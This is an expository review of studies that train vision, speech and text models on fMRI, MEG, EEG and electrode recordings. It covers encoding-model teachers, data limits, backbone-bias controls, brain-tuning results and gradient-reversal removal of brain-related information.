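The comparison of seven regions shows the main strength of fMRI, which is that one scanner can cover all of them while the same person looks at the same photographs. An electrode array samples only a small patch of one area. People can also do things in a scanner that monkeys can't, such as follow a story or weigh up an argument. Donoso proposes using such recordings to train general-purpose AI models, on the theory that brain activity contains information about human thinking that never shows up in what people write or do. His paper argues for this idea but reports no experiment, and the vision studies test only a modest version of it.

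Researchers can use animal recordings to answer questions about single neurons and timing that they can't answer with fMRI. Training on fMRI responses from even V1 made Shao and Ma's networks more robust, but their data can't show whether this came from V1's initial response to the picture or from signals that later regions sent back a fraction of a second afterwards, because fMRI adds the two together. Electrodes can separate them, as Fide and colleagues did in macaque IT when they compared early and late activity. EEG is fast enough but too coarse in space. An experiment that trained one network on the early part of macaque V1 responses and another on the late part could show whether feedback is what makes V1 responses useful for training.

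## Scarce recordings and model neurons as substitute teachers

Li et al., Safarani et al. and Shao et al. all trained networks mainly on the responses of model neurons, which an encoding model predicts, because real recordings are noisy and scarce. Model neurons can provide as many training examples as researchers want, but the network being trained is then learning from another artificial network.

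### How little data there is

The Natural Scenes Dataset, which Shao and colleagues used, is one of the largest fMRI collections for vision. Eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions in a scanner, looking at photographs for three seconds at a time, as *LinBridge* (2024) describes. Each person completed 22,000 to 30,000 trials. Because photographs appeared up to three times, each person saw only 9,000 to 10,000 different ones, according to *BOLDreams* (2025).

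Other datasets are no richer. In THINGS-EEG2, a public EEG dataset, ten people each saw 16,540 training photographs. Six volunteers in the Courtois NeuroMod project watched the sitcom *Friends* while a scanner took about 565,000 brain images, one every 1.49 seconds. That comes to 234 hours of scanning, or 39 hours per person.

OpenAI's CLIP, a vision network that many encoding models start from, learned from 400 million captioned images, at least 40,000 times as many as any one person saw in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Even the roughly 700,000 images in Djambazovska's macaque recordings are less than 0.2 percent of CLIP's total. The gap is wider for language. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 150 words a minute, 39 hours of speech contain about 350,000 words. Even at two tokens per word, Qwen3's training data was some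 50 million times as large.

### Repeats or variety

Experimenters must also decide how often to show the same picture. If each response contains independent noise with variance N, the sum of n responses has noise variance nN. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves N/n. The noise's standard deviation, or typical size, therefore shrinks by a factor of √n, so halving it takes four times as many showings.

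Suppose a scanner schedule allows 30,000 showings, and the noise in a voxel is twice as large as the differences between its responses to different pictures. (Its variance is then four times as large, as in the earlier noise ceiling example.) The experimenters could divide the showings in these ways:

| Different pictures | Showings of each | Noise after averaging | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
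| 30,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 1.15 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.37 | 88% |

Repeats are essential for testing a model. In a dataset that *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses, each of the 50 test images was shown 35 times, and averaging the responses cuts the noise almost sixfold. Repeats matter less for fitting an encoding model, because the fit already averages over all the trials. If a single showing has noise variance N, showing 10,000 pictures three times each gives 10,000 averages with noise variance N/3, so the noise variance in the fitted weights is proportional to N/30,000. Showing 30,000 pictures once each gives the same figure and covers three times as many pictures. Even so, the Deeprecon dataset has only 1,200 training photographs, each shown five times, according to *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025).

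When a brain loss compares a network directly with single recorded responses, this averaging has not been done beforehand, which is one reason to fit an encoding model first.

### From recordings to unlimited labels

*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) sets out the procedure for fMRI:

1. Record a person's responses to a set of images.
2. Fit an encoding model to these pairs, starting from one already trained on other people.
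3. Choose any number of new images and compute the response that the encoding model predicts for each.
4. Train the student on the predicted pairs together with the recorded ones.

In that paper, the student is a decoder, a network that infers what the person saw from their brain activity. When the student is a vision network, the predicted responses go into the brain loss instead.

The encoding model can remove noise from responses to images the subject saw, but for new images it has to extrapolate. Suppose a neuron's response is twice the brightness of a patch but levels off above a brightness of 0.7. Experimenters record 50 noisy responses at brightnesses between 0 and 0.5 and fit a line with a slope of 2.1. At 0.3 the line predicts 0.63, which is close to the true response of 0.60 and probably closer than any single recording. At 1.0 it predicts 2.1, but the true response is only 1.4.

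Li and colleagues applied the brain loss only to images that the mice had seen, so the advantage of their model neurons over raw recordings must have come from noise removal. Safarani and colleagues relied on both noise removal and extrapolation to images that their monkeys had not seen. The missing experiment is to train one network on predicted responses to the 24,000 images the monkeys saw and another on predicted responses to the same number of new images.

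*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) reports that models of the brain made larger errors the further test images lay from the training data. This is a problem for robustness research, which would benefit most from knowing how a brain responds to strange and degraded images. Donoso's proposal to train general-purpose AI models on brain data requires extrapolating even further. Donoso suggests starting with existing predictors because they cost nothing extra, but warns that their training data may not cover the signals involved in valuing options or carrying out a plan.

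Most encoding models also predict a single response per image, so they cannot reproduce the variation between trials, as *StimFlow* (2026) points out. That is an advantage for most student networks, but random variation was critical to the robustness of VOneNet, the classifier with a simulated V1, so averaging it away could remove something useful. *StimFlow* and *MindSimulator* (2025) generate responses by random sampling, so researchers could use them to test whether keeping the variation helps.

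### What current teachers can predict

The strongest teacher model so far is of the mouse visual cortex. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. They used these to train one shared network core, with separate parts for each mouse's eye position, its running and pupil size, and the preferences of each neuron. Then they froze the core and fitted only the separate parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video.

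They scored predictions by their correlation with the recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise allows. Models built on the shared core passed a median of 0.65 in every new mouse with less than 30 minutes of data, while models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 means explaining roughly 42 percent of the variance that a perfect model could explain, so even this teacher model's predictions contain substantial errors.

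The researchers also tested the models on five kinds of stimulus that were absent from training (still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and clouds of moving dots). The shared core helped on all five. On the striped patches, models with the shared core scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video, while single-mouse models needed more than an hour. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest orientation preferences, the model's predicted angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees. These results are unusually good evidence of extrapolation, although they cover only mice that were watching passively. Wang and colleagues did not use the model to train a vision network.

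*RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026) predicts human listeners' fMRI responses from the sound of speech. The model, trained on the *Friends* recordings, adds a small correction for each person to a shared response. It predicted the average responses of groups drawn from 324 new people, listening to new stories, better than TRIBE v2, a model about 80 times its size. These averages are easier to predict than one person's scan, because averaging over some 30 listeners removes much of the noise and most individual differences. With five minutes of a new person's data, the model improved on its general prediction. It also beat standard encoding models fitted to the same data at every length tested, up to 40 minutes.

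Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, used recordings from four of the *Friends* viewers to adapt nine much larger networks (4.7 to 104 billion parameters) that process video, sound and text. Low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small set of added weights, raised the correlation between predicted and recorded responses in all nine, by 0.032 to 0.066. In the network they studied most closely, the correlation on an unseen season rose from 0.287 to 0.322. Retraining 20.3 billion parameters instead gave 0.320, so changing more weights brought no benefit with this amount of data.

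When they trained the adaptation on three people and refitted only the readout for the fourth, it kept 97 percent of its benefit. But on new films unlike the series, the correlation fell from 0.322 to 0.222, though some of that drop may reflect noisier recordings.

More data and larger networks help more in some studies than in others. *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models* (2023) compared six vision models with 86 million to 4.4 billion parameters on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) reports that accuracy rose steadily with both the number of training samples and model size. Wang and colleagues credit most of their improvement to a larger dataset. But Ying and colleagues found only a loose relation between network size and accuracy, and Moussa and Toneva got no consistent gain from adding 113,000 scans of people listening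 to radio stories. Recordings from different laboratories may differ too much for simple pooling to work.

### High scores without information about the picture

A teacher model's score on EEG data can be misleading. Any picture that suddenly appears triggers a similar wave, so much of the EEG response to a photograph doesn't depend on what the photograph shows. A model that always outputs the average wave will therefore correlate well with every recording, but a student trained on its outputs will learn nothing about images.

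Zou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *SENSA*, separated the two parts by subtracting the average training response before computing the correlation. They tested Concept2Brain, which generates EEG from CLIP's representation of a picture. On THINGS-EEG2, its correlation with the recordings fell from 0.618 to 0.062 after the subtraction. A linear map from CLIP features reached 0.112 after subtraction, and their own generator reached 0.214. Zou and colleagues were comparing a rival system with their own, but another test on their own generator supports the method. When they paired its predictions with the wrong photographs, the ordinary correlation fell only from 0.677 to 0.637, while the correlation after subtraction fell from 0.200 to almost zero.

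The ranking can also depend on the score. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, Concept2Brain nearly matched *SynBrain* (2025), another generator, in ordinary correlation (0.817 against 0.823) but fell far behind it after subtraction (0.110 against 0.356). The corrected score is the relevant one for choosing a teacher.

### Whose biases does the student learn?

Most human encoding models are built on a network trained for another purpose. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) calls it infeasible to train a deep network from scratch on fMRI, because there is too little data to fit so many weights. It instead fits a linear map from the features of Inception V3, an image classifier, to brain responses. The predicted response to an image x is W f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's features and only W is fitted to brain data.

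So the student may learn the classifier's biases from targets that are treated as brain data. If f represents a cow on sand much like a camel on sand, no ordinary choice of W will separate them well, even if the person's brain does. The encoding model will predict a camel-like response to the cow, and the student will learn to match it.

How serious this is depends on the teacher. In Ying and colleagues' main network, a linear readout from the frozen features reached 89 percent of the adapted version's correlation (0.287 of 0.322), so most of what that teacher represents was there before it was trained on brain data. In Moussa and Toneva's speech model, by contrast, leaving the speech network untuned cut performance to about 60 percent. Wang and colleagues trained their core on neural responses alone, so it has no image classifier's biases to pass on. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of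 the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* notes that the best models of mouse neurons use this approach. A network trained only on neural responses still has biases from its architecture and training method, but these are easier to vary.

The objection matters for *NeuralOOD* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers used a pretrained model to predict fMRI responses to pictures and fused these predictions with a computer vision model. They report better generalization on two test sets that they built from ImageNet to differ from the training data, and conclude that knowledge from the human brain was responsible. But the predicted responses are computed from the same picture that the vision model receives, so fusing them in adds a second trained network. Combining two networks often improves accuracy, even when neither has anything to do with a brain. The researchers compared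 fusion methods and brain regions, but these comparisons cannot rule out that explanation.

### What a substitute can add

Information theory sets a limit here. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. According to the data-processing inequality, if A can affect C only through B, then I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B). Let θ stand for the way a particular brain responds to images, D for the recordings and L for the labels that the encoding model produces. If the encoding model learns about the brain only from D, then

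I(θ; L) ≤ I(θ; D)

A million labels thus contain no more information about that brain than the recordings did. In the brightness example, a million labels from the fitted line all have the slope of 2.1, so a student trained on them will learn 2.1 very precisely, even though the true slope is 2.

A pretrained network f complicates this because people took, selected and captioned the pictures it learned from, so f may itself contain information about human vision. The limit then becomes I(θ; D, f). The extra information may be real, but it did not come from the scanner, and researchers could give it to the student more easily by using f as the teacher.

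The inequality limits information, but not how easy that information is to use. An encoding model can combine evidence from thousands of noisy trials and supply it for the exact images the student is learning to classify. It can also draw on recordings from other subjects, as the shared mouse core does, in which case D includes those recordings too. Consistent with this, *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) concludes that synthetic responses help decoders when real data are scarce, but must be balanced against what is specific to the individual.

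### A control that separates brain from backbone

Safarani and colleagues' Oracle passed on robustness without any brain data, so a student's improvement alone does not show that the recordings helped. A suitable control would keep the network f, the images and the student the same, and replace only W with a random linear map W′, adjusted so that its outputs have the same variances and correlations as the predicted brain responses. Both teachers would then share the tendencies of f, but only the original would contain anything from the recordings. If their students did equally well, the brain data would have contributed nothing specific.

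Crossing the factors would be even more informative. Researchers could fit the same recordings on top of two networks with known, different biases, such as one that classifies by texture and one that classifies by shape. If a trait of the student changes with the network, it comes from the network. If the trait stays the same across networks and disappears with W′, it probably comes from the brain.

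The existing controls are only partial. Li and colleagues' VGG-19 teacher differed from their encoding model in both architecture and training, and Shao and colleagues' untrained encoding model lacked whatever a trained network might pass on.

New recordings would be the most direct test. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a suitable method, the inception loop, in which experimenters fit a model to a mouse's neurons, use it to design new images, and record the same neurons' responses to them. Images for which the model's predictions differ from the neurons' responses would distinguish the two sources. If a student trained on the model's predictions matches the model rather than the neurons on those images, it has learned the model's mistakes.

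## Tuning speech models on brain scans

Speech models convert speech audio into features that other programs can use, for instance to write a transcript. These features predict fMRI responses in the brain's language regions fairly well, which could mean that the models capture some of what a speaker is saying. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) tested whether the match instead depends on sound alone.

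Six people had heard and read the same stories in a scanner. The researchers compared two speech models, Meta's Wav2vec2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper, with three text models. They removed from each model's activities simple features of the stories, such as the number of letters or the phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. To do this, they fitted a linear map θ that predicts the activities, W, from a table of the features, L, and kept only the remainder, W − Lθ. They then measured how well an encoding model could predict brain activity from this remainder.

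The text models kept most of their accuracy in the language regions, but the speech models fell to chance there, even when given up to 64 seconds of audio at a time instead of two.

Removing sound features can also remove some information about meaning. One set of features recorded which of 858 pairs of neighbouring phonemes occurred, which is enough to identify many short words. Removing it reduced the text model BERT's accuracy in language regions by 20 to 40 percent. But this affects both text and speech models, so it doesn't explain why only the speech models fell to chance.

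### Six hours of stories as training data

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, tried to add the missing meaning by brain-tuning. They used public fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories (6.4 hours) from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They tuned three models of about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec2.0, the similar HuBERT, and Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound before the rest of Whisper writes the text.

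Wav2vec2.0, for example, takes in 16 seconds of audio and outputs a list of 768 numbers, called a token, for every 20 milliseconds. Moussa and colleagues average these roughly 800 tokens into one list, and a linear map called the projection head uses it to predict activity in 30,000 to 50,000 voxels. These voxels lie in the language regions and the auditory cortex, and all have a noise ceiling above 0.4. The loss is the squared error of the predictions. Training adjusts the projection head and the model's 12 main layers but not the feature extractor, which first turns the sound wave into numbers. Each participant gets a separate model because the number of usable voxels varies between people. The researchers use 24 stories for training, two for deciding when to stop and one for testing.

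They also trained four kinds of control model. The first learned from scans matched to the wrong parts of the stories, and the second continued its ordinary training on the same audio without scans. The third learned to reproduce the activity of a larger version of Whisper, and the fourth that of a text model (GPT-2 or Llama 2) that had processed the transcripts. Most of the vision experiments had no control that learned from another trained network.

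Brain-tuning improved predictions in the language regions by about 30 percent for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. In all three models, these predictions depended less on sound features after tuning, as measured by Oota and colleagues' removal test. Tuning with mismatched scans or with the larger Whisper made predictions in the language regions worse than the original model's.

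### Which tasks improved

The researchers then tested the tuned models on speech from other collections. For most tasks they froze the model and trained a linear classifier on each layer.

| Task | Mainly tests | Change after brain-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 39 phonemes occur in a clip | Sound | Among the two largest gains |
| Which of three phonetic types a sentence belongs to | Sound | Among the two largest gains |
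| Which of 35 command words someone spoke | Word form | Gain |
| Transcribing speech (Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT only) | Word form | Gain |
| Which of 46 actions a request calls for | Meaning | Gain |
| Which of six emotions a speaker expresses | Tone of voice | Slightly better in one model, slightly worse in two |

The two largest gains were on tests of speech sounds, though Moussa and colleagues present the results as better semantic understanding. The three sentence types differ in the range and density of their phonemes, not in meaning. The researchers argue that both tasks must benefit from meaning, since tuning on text models helped with the same two. A simpler explanation is that the words can be identified from a text model's activity, and the phonemes can be worked out from the words.

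Choosing the right action, such as setting an alarm when someone asks to be woken at eight, is the task that comes closest to testing meaning. But Moussa and colleagues cite earlier work that found speech models solve such tasks mostly by sound. Moussa's team also measured distances between words, which is better evidence of whether the models represent meaning. Speech models usually represent "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god". Tuning weakened this bias toward similar sounds over similar meanings in the last layers of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT.

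The size of the gains is hard to judge because the researchers show them only in graphs, and mostly as averages over layers. Suppose a model's early, middle and late layers score 60, 80 and 60, and tuning raises the late layers to 82. The average rises by more than 7 points, but the best score rises by only 2. The gains for Whisper's encoder were large partly because the original often scored close to chance. Whisper as a whole transcribes speech well, so its encoder must contain information about words that a linear classifier could not extract.

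### Do the layers follow the brain's order?

Moussa and Toneva examined individual layers in a follow-up, *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025). In the original Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, the upper-middle layers predicted the language regions best, and the last layers predicted them about as poorly as the early ones. After brain-tuning, prediction accuracy mostly kept rising towards the last layers. The last layers also became the best for recognizing phonemes and sentence types, while the early layers remained best for basic properties of the sound. Brain-tuning had little effect on recognizing single command words.

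Moussa and Toneva conclude that the tuned models better reflect the brain's progress from sound to meaning. But the training setup alone could produce much of this order. The brain loss was applied to the output of the last layer, and most of the voxels were in language regions, so training pushed the last layers most directly to predict those regions. Moussa and Toneva compared the tuned models only with the originals. They could test whether the order comes from the brain data by training the same layer to predict a text model's activity instead and checking whether the same order appears.

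### Results from two other teams

*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tuned WavLM, a speech model similar to HuBERT, on 18 to 20 hours of brain recordings from each of three people in the same public collection. It used low-rank adaptation to train only 166,000 weights added to the model. Prediction accuracy averaged over the cortex rose by 12.5 percent, about the same gain as from retraining all the weights.

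They too found that the later layers came to contain more information about word meaning and less about sound. They also noticed a drop in accuracy in early auditory cortex and suspected that the language regions were outvoting it, since auditory cortex supplied at most 2,700 of more than 80,000 voxels. When they tuned a model on auditory cortex alone, accuracy there improved by 5.5 percent, compared with 4 percent for the model tuned on all of cortex. (The second figure is also a gain, so the drop must have affected only part of the area.)

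The model tuned only on auditory cortex, a small area that mostly processes sound, still improved by 11 percent outside that area, compared with 13 percent for the model tuned on the whole cortex. This is impressive generalization, but it also suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on anything specific to the language regions.

In *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* (2025), Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues tuned SoundNet, a small network for recognizing everyday sounds with about 2.5 million parameters, on scans of six people watching three seasons of *Friends*. On a fourth season, the tuned networks predicted brain activity substantially better than the original. They also did better on HEAR, a large set of listening tests, especially on tests with few training examples, where they were comparable to the best competing models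 of any size. Comparing the tuned networks with the original SoundNet does not show how much of the improvement came from the content of the scans and how much from further training.

All three teams found that tuning improved predictions for sounds the models had not been trained on. Vattikonda and colleagues and Moussa and colleagues both found that it shifts speech models from sound towards words and meaning, but they used the same recordings. Freteault and colleagues' results independently support the finding that tuning improves performance on listening tasks, but not that it improves how models handle meaning specifically.

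### One person or several

The teams disagree about whether to combine data from different participants. Freteault and colleagues found that networks tuned on one person's data often matched or outperformed networks tuned on the whole group's. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), Moussa and Toneva got better results by combining participants' data.

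They mapped each person's scans onto a common model of the cortical surface, so one projection head could work for everyone. For each batch of audio, they updated the model on one participant's responses, then on the next participant's. This worked better than averaging responses across participants, perhaps because averaging discards useful individual detail. They trained on the three people with the most data, about 16 hours each, and kept five others for testing.

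An encoding model for a new person normally needs hours of that person's scans. With features from the jointly tuned model, a fifth of the data, or a little over one of the 6.4 hours of stories the new listeners had heard, was enough to match the original speech model's best accuracy. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data. With all the data, the jointly tuned model's accuracy was up to 50 percent higher than the original's. The jointly tuned model also improved predictions for 16 people in a different dataset, who had listened to a story it had never processed, and did nearly as well as a model tuned on those 16 people.

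Combining participants helped with new people only when the model had more than about six hours of stories to learn from. With less, tuning on one person worked equally well. Freteault and colleagues had far more than six hours, so a shortage of data does not explain their result. But SoundNet is about a thirty-sixth the size of Wav2vec2.0 and may have been too small to benefit from several people's data. The way they combined participants may also have mattered.

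### From slow scans to fast electrodes

All three teams had tested their tuned models' predictions of brain activity only on more fMRI, so the predictions could in principle have improved because the models had learned something about fMRI rather than about how brains process speech. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, tested this possibility using recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. They tuned WavLM on fMRI recordings of three people, froze it, and used its features to predict activity at 1,268 electrodes in nine surgical patients listening to a half-hour podcast.

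The tuned features predicted the electrodes better than the original ones did, most clearly in the auditory cortex and language areas. The scanner had taken an image every two seconds, which is too slow to show any fluctuation faster than one cycle in four seconds. Yet predictions also improved for faster activity, where the power of the prediction error fell by 0.60 percent, compared with 1.16 percent for slower activity. These gains were small but consistent across electrodes.

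A network can learn about fast events from a slow signal because it still processes the full sound wave. Suppose a brain region responds to every "s". Its blood oxygen over several seconds then reflects how many there were, and a network that predicts it well has to detect each one. Detecting each "s" also helps the network predict what an electrode records at that moment. Consistent with this, Vaidya and colleagues halved the time resolution of the fMRI data and found no significant loss in predicting the electrode recordings, though most of the usable fMRI signal was in slower fluctuations anyway.

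The tuned model's advantage in predicting voltages in other people, who heard a different recording, is good evidence that tuning teaches a model about brains and not just about one scanner. Head movement, breathing and the layout of a person's blood vessels all affect an fMRI scan, but learning their effects would not have given the model this advantage. Tuning on scans from more stories improved predictions further at 176 of the 219 electrodes that responded clearly to speech.

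The experiment does not show that the improvement required brain data. Better speech features, whatever their source, should help predict activity in any brain that is listening to speech. Vaidya and colleagues mention that tuning on phonemes or word meanings can also make a model more brain-like, but they did not test whether such a model would predict the electrode recordings equally well.

### Brain scans against transcripts

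Three of the studies compared brain-tuning with tuning on a text model's activity for transcripts of the same stories. Moussa and colleagues found that Wav2vec2.0 did slightly better on phonemes and sentence types, the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most, when it was tuned on Llama 2 instead of brain scans. In their study of several participants, Moussa and Toneva found that brain-tuning matched tuning on Llama 2 on these tasks once the model had enough scans. Vattikonda and colleagues measured how well a linear map could recover word meanings from WavLM's output layer and found no clear difference between the two kinds of tuning.

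Tuning WavLM on real brain scans raised its accuracy at predicting fMRI by 12.5 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for tuning on features from Llama, a text model. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the scans may contain relevant meaning that Llama lacks. The 1.4-point difference is weak support for this, because only the brain-tuned model was trained on the kind of data used in the test.

Neither group trained the same speech models to produce transcripts, as engineers do to build a speech recognizer, and then ran the full set of tests. Such a comparison would probably favour transcripts, since collecting them doesn't require a scanner. The text-based controls learned from the same few hours of stories as the brain-tuned models, whereas OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. For someone who only wants a better speech model, training on text currently looks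 cheaper than training on brain scans and at least as effective.

The gains may also be smaller for larger speech models. Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning brought the small version of HuBERT close to a version more than three times its size, but that the benefit shrank as they tuned larger models on the same scans. The benefit also shrank with fewer scans, so larger models may need more recordings than anyone has yet made.

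## Adding and removing brain-related information in text language models

Researchers tuned text models on brain recordings five years before Moussa and colleagues did the same with speech models. Text models already represent much of the meaning that speech models lack, so it is less obvious what brain recordings could add to them. One team therefore also ran the opposite experiment, removing the information that predicts brain activity and measuring what the model loses.

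### BERT and a chapter of *Harry Potter*

*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words in books and Wikipedia articles, to predict recordings of brain activity from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The words appeared one at a time, for half a second each. The fMRI recordings came from nine people and the usable MEG recordings from eight. To predict each fMRI image, the researchers gave BERT the preceding 20 words and fitted a linear layer from its output to the voxels. For MEG, the model predicted 6,120 numbers per word, one for each of 306 sensors at each of 20 moments. Training could change all of BERT's weights.

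The researchers took the predicted activity for 20 fMRI images and checked which of two sets of real images it was closer to, so guessing would be right half the time. Tuned BERT did better than the original on many voxels, especially in language regions. It also did better for other people when the researchers tuned it on the participant with the most predictable activity, froze it and refitted only the linear layer for the others.

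Transfer between recording methods was less reliable. For some participants, tuning on MEG first and then on fMRI gave slightly better fMRI predictions than tuning on fMRI alone, but for others it made no difference or was worse. A single model trained on all participants' MEG and fMRI data beat the original BERT but not the models tuned on each person separately.

The researchers also ran two tuned models on GLUE, a standard set of English language tasks. The model tuned on MEG improved from 61.0 to 65.4 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 89.0 to 91.7 percent at judging whether a sentence answers a question. Most other scores moved by half a point or less, and both models got slightly worse at rating how similar two sentences are. The test with the largest gain has only 277 questions, so the gain amounts to about 12 more correct answers. The model tuned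 on both kinds of recording gained just one point on that test. The scores for the original BERT came from another published source, not a new run under the same conditions. Schwartz and colleagues claim only that tuning did no harm, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

### Readers of English and Chinese

If brain recordings contain information about meaning, tuning a model on recordings of a person reading one language might improve its performance in another. Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, tested this with fMRI from bilingual people who read stories in English and Chinese. They tuned models trained on one language or many, then tested them on GLUE and CLUE, a similar set of Chinese tasks. The numbers of tasks that improved were as follows.

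| Test | Language of the scans | One-language model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (GLUE) | Same as the test | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| English (GLUE) | The other language | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Chinese (CLUE) | Same as the test | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Chinese (CLUE) | The other language | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

They also report improvement on two of three tests in German, French and Spanish, which the participants did not speak fluently.

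These counts do not measure the size of the gains. If each task were equally likely to improve or worsen, independently of the others, at least 7 of 9 would improve about 9 percent of the time and all 9 about 0.2 percent of the time. The multilingual results are therefore hard to explain by chance, although tasks tested on the same model are not really independent.

Negi and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared meaning, which they say the bilingual brain represents the same way in both languages. As evidence, they report that tuning on scans of bilingual readers worked better than tuning on scans of monolingual readers in 6 of 7 comparisons. But the two sets of scans come from different people, so differences in the amount or quality of the data could also matter. Tuning on the other language helped at least as much as tuning on the same one, which fits both shared meaning and a general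 benefit of further training. Tuning on scans matched to the wrong sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

### Gradient reversal

Adding brain data to a model's training can show that the data helps, but not whether the model depends on the brain-related information it already has. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tried to remove that information while keeping the model's ability to predict words. They call the result a brain-misaligned model, where "misaligned" refers to representations, not values.

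Their method, gradient reversal, attaches two output layers, or heads, to the language model. One predicts words and the other, a linear map, predicts voxels. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The model processes a passage that a participant read in the scanner, and each head makes its predictions.
2. The brain loss is the average, over voxels, of minus the squared correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Backpropagation computes the gradients of this loss.
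3. The brain head's own weights change in the usual direction, so the head gets better at predicting the scans.
4. Where the gradient passes from the brain head into the language model, its sign flips. The model's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the scans harder to predict.
5. The gradient from the word-prediction head passes through unchanged, so the model continues to learn to predict words.

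Suppose a voxel responds to whether a sentence mentions a person, P, and a unit in the model has activity aP + bQ, where Q is an unrelated property that varies as much as P. The squared correlation between the unit and the voxel is a²/(a² + b²), which is 0.5 when a and b are both 1. At that point, its slope is 0.5 with respect to a and −0.5 with respect to b. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary brain-tuning would change a to 1.05 and b to 0.95, raising the squared correlation to about 0.55. Gradient reversal would change a to 0.95 and b to 1.05, lowering it to about 0.45. After enough steps of gradient reversal, the unit would no longer indicate whether the sentence mentions a person.

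Squaring the correlation matters because a correlation of −1 is as informative as one of 1. A reversed loss based on the plain correlation could push the model towards exactly backwards predictions, which a new linear map could correct by changing the sign. The squared correlation is lowest at zero, where the unit has no linear relation to the voxel.

Merlin and Toneva combined the losses as

total loss = 0.1 × word loss + 10 × brain loss

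The researchers chose the weight for words by comparing the sizes of the two losses before training. A hundredfold difference in weights is less extreme than it looks because squared correlations with fMRI are small. For example, with a word loss of 3 and an average squared correlation of 0.03, both weighted terms would have a size of 0.3.

### The control and the test

The shuffled control, called the brain-preserving model, went through the same procedure, including gradient reversal, but with the scans in random order. A third version, the brain-tuned model, learned from correctly matched scans without gradient reversal.

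The researchers used three small models: BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation on two public fMRI datasets. In one, eight people each read a chapter of *Harry Potter* during about 40 minutes of scanning, which produced 1,211 images per person. In the other, six people read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, which produced 4,028 images per person. Training used only voxels in language regions with a noise ceiling above 0.05.

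A comparison qualified if the misaligned model predicted a participant's brain activity significantly worse than the control did, but the two models' word predictions did not differ significantly. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants qualified. These criteria are a sensible check that the removal worked, and they do not select for poor performance on language tasks, but they limit the results to cases where removal was possible without an obvious loss of word prediction.

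The language tests came from Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 datasets on grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. One test contrasts "the cucumber was hurled into the air" with "the cucumber were hurled into the air". As in the tests of speech models, a small classifier trained on the frozen model's activity has to identify the correct sentence. Holmes therefore measures what information a classifier can extract from a model's activity, not how well the model writes or answers questions.

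Each participant had four pairs of models, one for each part of the text held out from training. For every pair and dataset, Merlin and Toneva ran the classifier with six random seeds and counted a win only if one model was significantly better. If the control wins with two of the four pairs, the misaligned model wins with one, and the last pair shows no significant difference, the win rates on that dataset are 0.5 and 0.25. Win rates measure how consistently one model is better but not by how much, because a win by one percentage point counts the same as a win by twenty.

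### The results with three models

On average across the six combinations of model and dataset, the control won significantly more often than the misaligned model (p < 0.05), but the results for individual combinations were less consistent.

| Model and stories | Control against misaligned model | Brain-tuned against original model |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Control better (p < 0.001) | No significant overall difference |
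| BERT, *Moth* | Control better (p < 0.01) | Tuned better (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Control better, but p = 0.055 | No significant overall difference |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | Inconsistent | Tuned better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Control better (p < 0.001) | Tuned better (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, *Moth* | Control better (p < 0.001) | Tuned better (p < 0.01) |

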